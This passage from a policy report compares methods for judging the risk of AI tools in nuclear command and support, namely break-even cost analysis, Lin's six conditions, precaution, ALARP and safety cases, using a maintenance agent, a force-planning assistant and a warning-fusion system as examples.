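If a war would cost $100 trillion, a tool that saves $50 million a year breaks even when it raises the annual probability of that war by 1 in 2 million. A tool that adds more risk than that does more harm than good on average.

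The White House budget office recommends this kind of break-even analysis when an agency can't put a value on an important cost or benefit. Its guidance, quoted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), tells the agency to work out how large the missing costs would have to be "before the rule would yield zero net benefits". This avoids having to estimate the added risk in advance, but someone still has to decide whether the actual risk is above or below the break-even point. No test can settle that, because confirming a rate of 1 in 2 million a year would take about 6 million years without a failure.

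The $100 trillion figure is only an illustration. *Global Nuclear Effects* (Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams, 2025) found no comprehensive study since the Cold War of the economic cost of nuclear use, and the older studies disagree widely. In 1973 Dresch and Baum calculated that US output could return to 80 percent of its earlier level within nine years of a 500-megaton attack. In 1987 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), using a model that included how industries depend on each other, concluded that much smaller attacks on industries such as oil refining could starve most of the population and leave the survivors at a near-medieval standard of living for decades. Most of the optimistic studies assumed that laws, markets and property rights would survive. Insurers regard the loss as unquantifiable and exclude it from their policies.

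Another approach is to put a value on the lives lost. If a million people would each pay $11.80 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the low end of that range. They calculate that cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $1.27 trillion to the United States. This implies a loss of about $1,270 trillion from American deaths alone.

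Denkenberger and Pearce (2017), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food in the United States*, put American deaths in a full-scale war with Russia at about 100 million, which gives $700 trillion at the same value per life. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, which might be a better guide to the cost of a single nuclear explosion. The illustrative $100 trillion is modest compared with the $700 trillion figure. At $11.8 million per life, it corresponds to about 8.5 million American deaths, not counting property or deaths abroad.

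The table shows the annual break-even probability for different losses and savings. Davis's 10,000 hours would be a saving of roughly $1 million at the $100 an hour assumed earlier.

| Assumed loss | Tool saves $1 million a year | Tool saves $50 million a year | Tool saves $1 billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $16 trillion | 1 in 16 million | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
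| $700 trillion | 1 in 700 million | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 700,000 |
| $1,270 trillion | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 1.3 million |

Even the largest of these probabilities, 1 in 16,000, would take 48,000 years to confirm, so a better estimate of the loss would not make testing possible. The table also shows that meeting a strict safety limit may not be enough to justify a tool. Assuming a $100 trillion loss, a tool that used up all of Saltini and Pan's proposed limit of 1 in 10 million would cost $10 million a year in expected losses, so it would not be worth having if it saved only 10,000 hours a year.

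The break-even point is easier to judge as a share of the existing risk. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, a break-even point of 1 in 2 million is 1/2,000 of that risk. A tool that finds spare parts almost certainly can't change the chance of war by that much, but software that filters which warnings reach a president easily could.

The same calculation works for tools that make war less likely. Cutting a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 by 1 percent would be worth $1 billion a year, twenty times the savings in the example. At Shulman and Thornley's lower estimate of nuclear risk, about 3 percent over a century, the same cut would still be worth about $300 million a year. So if a tool can affect nuclear use, its effect on the risk will usually outweigh its savings. But Scouras warns that analysts often don't know whether a proposed measure would raise or lower the risk of nuclear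 war. If a tool that saves $50 million a year might change the risk by 1 percent in either direction, its net value lies somewhere between a loss of $950 million and a gain of $1.05 billion a year.

Break-even analysis is easy to abuse. An opponent can reject a useful tool by imagining a one-in-25-million chance that it leads to war, and a supporter can justify almost any expense by claiming that it cuts the risk of war by 1 percent. The National Academies point out that the method doesn't address whether an action would produce the expected benefit.

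Simple cost-benefit analysis also treats each decision separately. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017) argues that this approach breaks down when a society faces several possible catastrophes, because the value of averting one depends on what the society does about the others. That probably matters more for a national budget than for one piece of software. But AI tools that share a model can fail together, and adding up their separate risks would then give the wrong total.

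### Lin's six conditions

An agency could instead rate tools as low or high risk without calculating anything, but experts disagree about the ratings. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates decision support as relatively low risk, whereas participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought it could present extreme risks. Both may be right, because "decision support" covers everything from a searchable manual to software that recommends a strike.

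Herbert Lin's conditions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* are more specific. An application is less risky if:

- mistakes would have minor consequences, as with most predictive maintenance
- companies are working on something similar, so the military can learn from their experience
- people have enough time to review the output, as they do when choosing targets long before a war but not during one
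- users can compare the output with a clear right answer
- the rest of the system can keep working competently without the AI
- something independent of the AI can limit the worst consequences of a failure.

Lin deliberately doesn't combine the six into one score. He calls them "incommensurate", meaning they have no common unit. For example, nobody can say how many extra minutes of review would make up for the lack of a clear right answer.

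Lin suggests that an application makes more sense the more conditions it meets, which comes close to counting them equally. That could be misleading. An AI system able to launch missiles, Lin's own example, would be less dangerous if someone could disable a missile launched by accident, but it would still be a terrible idea. It would be safer to consider the stakes first. A low-stakes tool can fail several of the other conditions without much harm, but the agency should want all five met when the stakes are high.

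The answer can also differ between countries. Lin argues that nobody can assess nuclear AI separately from a country's forces and plans. A country with vulnerable missiles might launch them before an attack arrives, so a false warning is more dangerous there than in a country that can safely wait.

Lin's six conditions require far less data than break-even analysis, and staff could apply them in an afternoon. But they cover only risk. A useless tool could meet all six, so an agency would still have to measure what the tool saves.

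### Precaution and the risks of old systems

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Maven project, recommends a stricter approach. Writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2025, he argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are essential but not sufficient. He therefore thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, which says that when a mistake could be catastrophic and knowledge is poor, those who want a change must show that it is safe.

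Shanahan worries most about errors that spread. Suppose a language model summarises shipping reports for an ordinary intelligence office and leaves out a caveat. A second model uses the summary to assess a rival's readiness for war, and a nuclear planner reads the assessment. None of this software belongs to the nuclear command system, and the planner may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan also worries about AI agents, because he expects that enforcing prohibitions on an agent will be much harder than directing it towards a task.

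Shanahan doesn't want to stop all adoption. He expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific discovery, and says it may often add clear value at minimal risk. He also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That rule would add very little work and be worth having even if his other fears turned out to be exaggerated.

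Keeping an old system is risky too, which makes precaution difficult. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT and a former official on the US Joint Staff, notes that US missile warning is already highly automated. He judges the danger of an AI false alarm to be "likely modest compared to the risk" from the existing system. AI might also prevent human mistakes such as those of 2007, when airmen unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana. Lin adds that AI could help screen personnel by flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, which a person would then review.

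Long's comparison is the right one to make, but the essay gives no figures for either system. The possible harm may also be larger than the possible benefit. Suppose the present warning system contributes 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of war. Engineers are 90 percent sure that a new system would reduce this to 1 in 100,000, but they see a 10 percent chance that it would raise it to 1 in 1,000. The average for the new system is

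0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 = about 1.1 in 10,000

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a new system will cut risk to a tenth of the old system's level, and a 10 percent chance that the engineers are wrong and it will raise risk to ten times that level. The new system's expected risk is then 9 percent higher than the old system's, because the increase if the engineers are wrong is ten times as large as the reduction if they are right.

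If the new system is better, each year of delay also forgoes a reduction worth $9 billion on the $100 trillion assumption. The agency should therefore run the new system beside the old one, sending its output to evaluators rather than command posts. This trial could reveal a bad system before anyone relied on it, but it would probably take place in calm conditions, so the agency would also need exercises that simulate a crisis.

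Precaution alone can't settle a choice between two dangerous options, and sometimes the old system is disappearing anyway because nobody makes its parts. Precaution is more useful for deciding the order of steps and who has to provide the evidence. The new tool should start with no influence on decisions, and its supporters should have to show why it deserves more.

### As low as reasonably practicable

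Safety engineers often follow a rule called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). They keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be far out of proportion to the risk it would remove. They apply this test to each missing safeguard, unlike break-even analysis, which covers the tool as a whole.

A tool can pass a break-even test and still fail ALARP, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a tool saves $50 million a year and adds a 1 in 10 million chance of war, which is an expected loss of $10 million if a war is assumed to cost $100 trillion. The tool easily breaks even. But if a $1 million safety check would remove nine-tenths of the added risk, it would prevent $9 million in expected losses, so ALARP would require the agency to add it.

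ALARP normally applies below an upper limit, above which no benefit justifies the risk. Khlaaf and West argue that this limit should come from democratic deliberation, with engineers supplying the numbers. They object to AI companies setting limits for technology they want to sell. They base this on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life.

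The risk of nuclear war may already exceed that limit. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a war that kills 100 million of 330 million Americans amounts to about 300 expected deaths a year per million people, three times Starr's upper bound. Society has never agreed to apply his figure to war, and some would argue that nuclear deterrence saves more lives than it endangers. But the comparison is a good reason to look first for AI tools that lower the existing risk, even if they save no money.

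Setting a risk limit requires value judgements that no calculation can replace. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty. The paper reports finding no good general guidance on setting such limits, so it looks for common ground among industries including aviation and nuclear power.

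Once there is a limit, engineers can write a safety case to show that the tool meets it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. For the Minuteman III agent, it might include the following:

| Claim | Evidence | What could prove it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can't alter maintenance records | Tests of its account permissions | Somebody gives it editing rights to save time |
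| Engineers catch dangerous forecasts | A trial with planted errors | Engineers check less carefully after months of good results |
| Nobody uses its forecasts to choose missiles for a strike | A list of everyone who receives them | A planner copies a forecast into another file |

The last column matters because people who want a tool approved tend to look for evidence in its favour. Khlaaf and West note that safety engineers have long countered this by including "defeaters", claims that would undermine the argument if true. Khlaaf and West also criticise AI companies for borrowing the term "safety case" while making claims too vague to check, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe".

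Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This seems to conflict with Long's comparison. A model that misreads warnings no more often than an officer does could also make the whole system less safe, because command posts that shared it would all make the same mistake. Long's comparison still makes sense if it compares whole systems rather than one officer with one model.

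### Three applications compared

The three examples below are a data agent for missile maintenance, like the one the Air Force wants for the Minuteman III; an assistant that plans the movement of bombers, tankers and crews and can draft new nuclear options; and a system that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one warning assessment. The labour savings are invented and valued at $100 an hour, and the break-even probabilities assume a loss of $100 trillion.

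| | Maintenance data agent | Force-planning assistant | Warning-fusion system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | Staff find parts problems sooner and save 20,000 hours ($2 million) a year | Staff produce plans sooner and save 50,000 hours ($5 million) a year | Faster and perhaps more reliable warning; staff save 10,000 hours ($1 million) a year |
| Path to nuclear use | Long: wrong forecasts reach strike planners, or leaders misjudge which missiles work | Shorter: a rival misreads a movement, or a president chooses a badly drafted option | Very short: a president believes a false warning |
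| Evidence available | Engineers can check answers against drawings and failed parts | Planners can check fuel and timing, but not a rival's reaction | Many recorded launches, but no nuclear attacks |
| Break-even analysis | 1 in 50 million a year; probably passes | 1 in 20 million a year; probably passes for routine logistics, unclear in a crisis | 1 in 100 million a year; the answer depends on whether it raises or lowers the risk |
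| Lin's conditions | Meets all six if it can't change records | Meets five or six for routine logistics, one or two for nuclear options in a crisis | Meets one or two if officers keep the original sensor data |
| Precaution | Use it, but keep it out of strike planning | Use it for routine logistics; test the rest in exercises | Run it beside the existing system only |
| ALARP and a safety case | Achievable with limited access and regular checks | Achievable for logistics, but not yet for nuclear options | Not achievable as the only source of warning; possibly achievable as an extra check |

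The methods largely agree on the maintenance agent, provided that it can't edit records and its forecasts stay out of strike planning. The Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks" for this purpose, which would require a new review, new tests and new authorisation before a support tool could move closer to nuclear decisions. Break-even analysis could still produce an objection, because with a loss of $1,270 trillion, the agent would have to add less than 1 in 635 million to the annual probability of that loss, and nobody could prove that. Insisting on proof would be unreasonable here, because the path to nuclear use is so long and so many people could interrupt it.

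Whether the planning assistant is worth its risk depends more on when people use it than on the software. Long places planning among the less risky uses, and notes that bomber planners already use software to model routes. But Long warns that rapid planning could cause problems if the rest of the command system can't keep up. Shanahan thinks the dangers of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. An agency could accept both views by letting the assistant schedule routine flights and disabling the function that drafts nuclear options. It would have to do this in advance, because officers in a crisis will naturally turn to the tool they use every day.

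Under that restriction, a president who needed an unplanned option might get a worse one, or none in time. Faster drafting might also allow the smaller response that Ford describes. Break-even analysis can include such a benefit, but only if someone estimates how often it would occur. Under the precautionary approach, the assistant's supporters would first have to show in exercises that officers using it chose better options, and didn't just receive more of them.

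Break-even analysis and safety cases differ most over warning fusion. Break-even analysis allows officials to act on their best guess when evidence is missing. If Long is right that AI adds little danger to an already automated system, even a small improvement could justify adoption, since a 1 percent cut in the risk of war would be worth about 1,000 times the labour savings. With a safety case, however, missing evidence is a reason to refuse, and it would take about 38 years of events to show that the single fused model described earlier matched two independent sensors.

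If an AI system could by itself persuade a president that an attack is under way, not deploying it is the better default. Staff can correct a bad maintenance forecast and compare the results next year, but nobody can count on a second chance after a false warning leads to a launch. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) treats the role of humans and the degree to which an AI system becomes a single point of failure as key factors in the level of risk, and designers can change both.

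The agency could keep the separate satellite and radar reports and use the fused assessment only as an additional opinion. Suppose the extra displays and staff cost $20 million a year. On the $100 trillion assumption, they would be worth the money if they lowered the yearly chance of war by more than 1 in 5 million, which is one five-thousandth of a 1 in 1,000 risk. They would probably lower it by that much, since they preserve the independent check that exposed earlier false alarms. Supporters of any of the four methods could reasonably accept this design after a successful parallel trial.

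The weight each method deserves therefore depends on how close the tool is to a launch decision. Measured savings should count most for tools far from that decision, where plenty of people can catch an error. For tools close to it, the agency should give almost no weight to savings in staff time and rely mainly on a safety case and a precautionary trial.

### The records an agency would need

An agency would have to keep several kinds of record to make these comparisons:

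- **Time and cost.** Staff hours before and after the tool arrives, including checking and rework, and the tool's total cost.
- **Use and errors.** How often people use the tool, every error or near miss they find, how serious it was and which safeguard stopped it.
- **Errors under the old method.** The same information for the system that the tool would replace.
- **Destinations.** Every office and system that receives the output, with a label that stays attached to show that AI contributed.
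- **Versions and access.** Which model was running, what it could read or change, and when someone last tested that version with its users.
- **Rejected safeguards.** What each would have cost, how much risk it might have removed, and who decided against it.
- **Assumptions.** The loss and the risk limit that officials used, and who approved them.

The records of ordinary errors are especially valuable because these errors are common enough to count. Suppose 20 serious mistakes a year reach a duty officer under the old method and 10 under the new one. After one year, the difference could be luck. If it continues for a second year, the totals would be 40 and 20, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. The agency would then have evidence that one of the steps that could lead to nuclear war had become less common, though it still wouldn't know the chance of war itself.

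Much of this information would have to stay secret, but an agency could share it with cleared auditors and with other commands that use the same model. The Federation of American Scientists proposes regular channels for military operators, laboratories and AI developers to share incident reports. If a maintenance office found that a model dropped warnings from long documents, a planning staff could check its own copy for the same fault before the fault affected its work.

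Data on errors under the old method will probably be the hardest to collect, because colleagues who correct each other's mistakes rarely write them down. The agency should start recording these errors before it buys the tool, because nobody can reconstruct them once the old method is gone.
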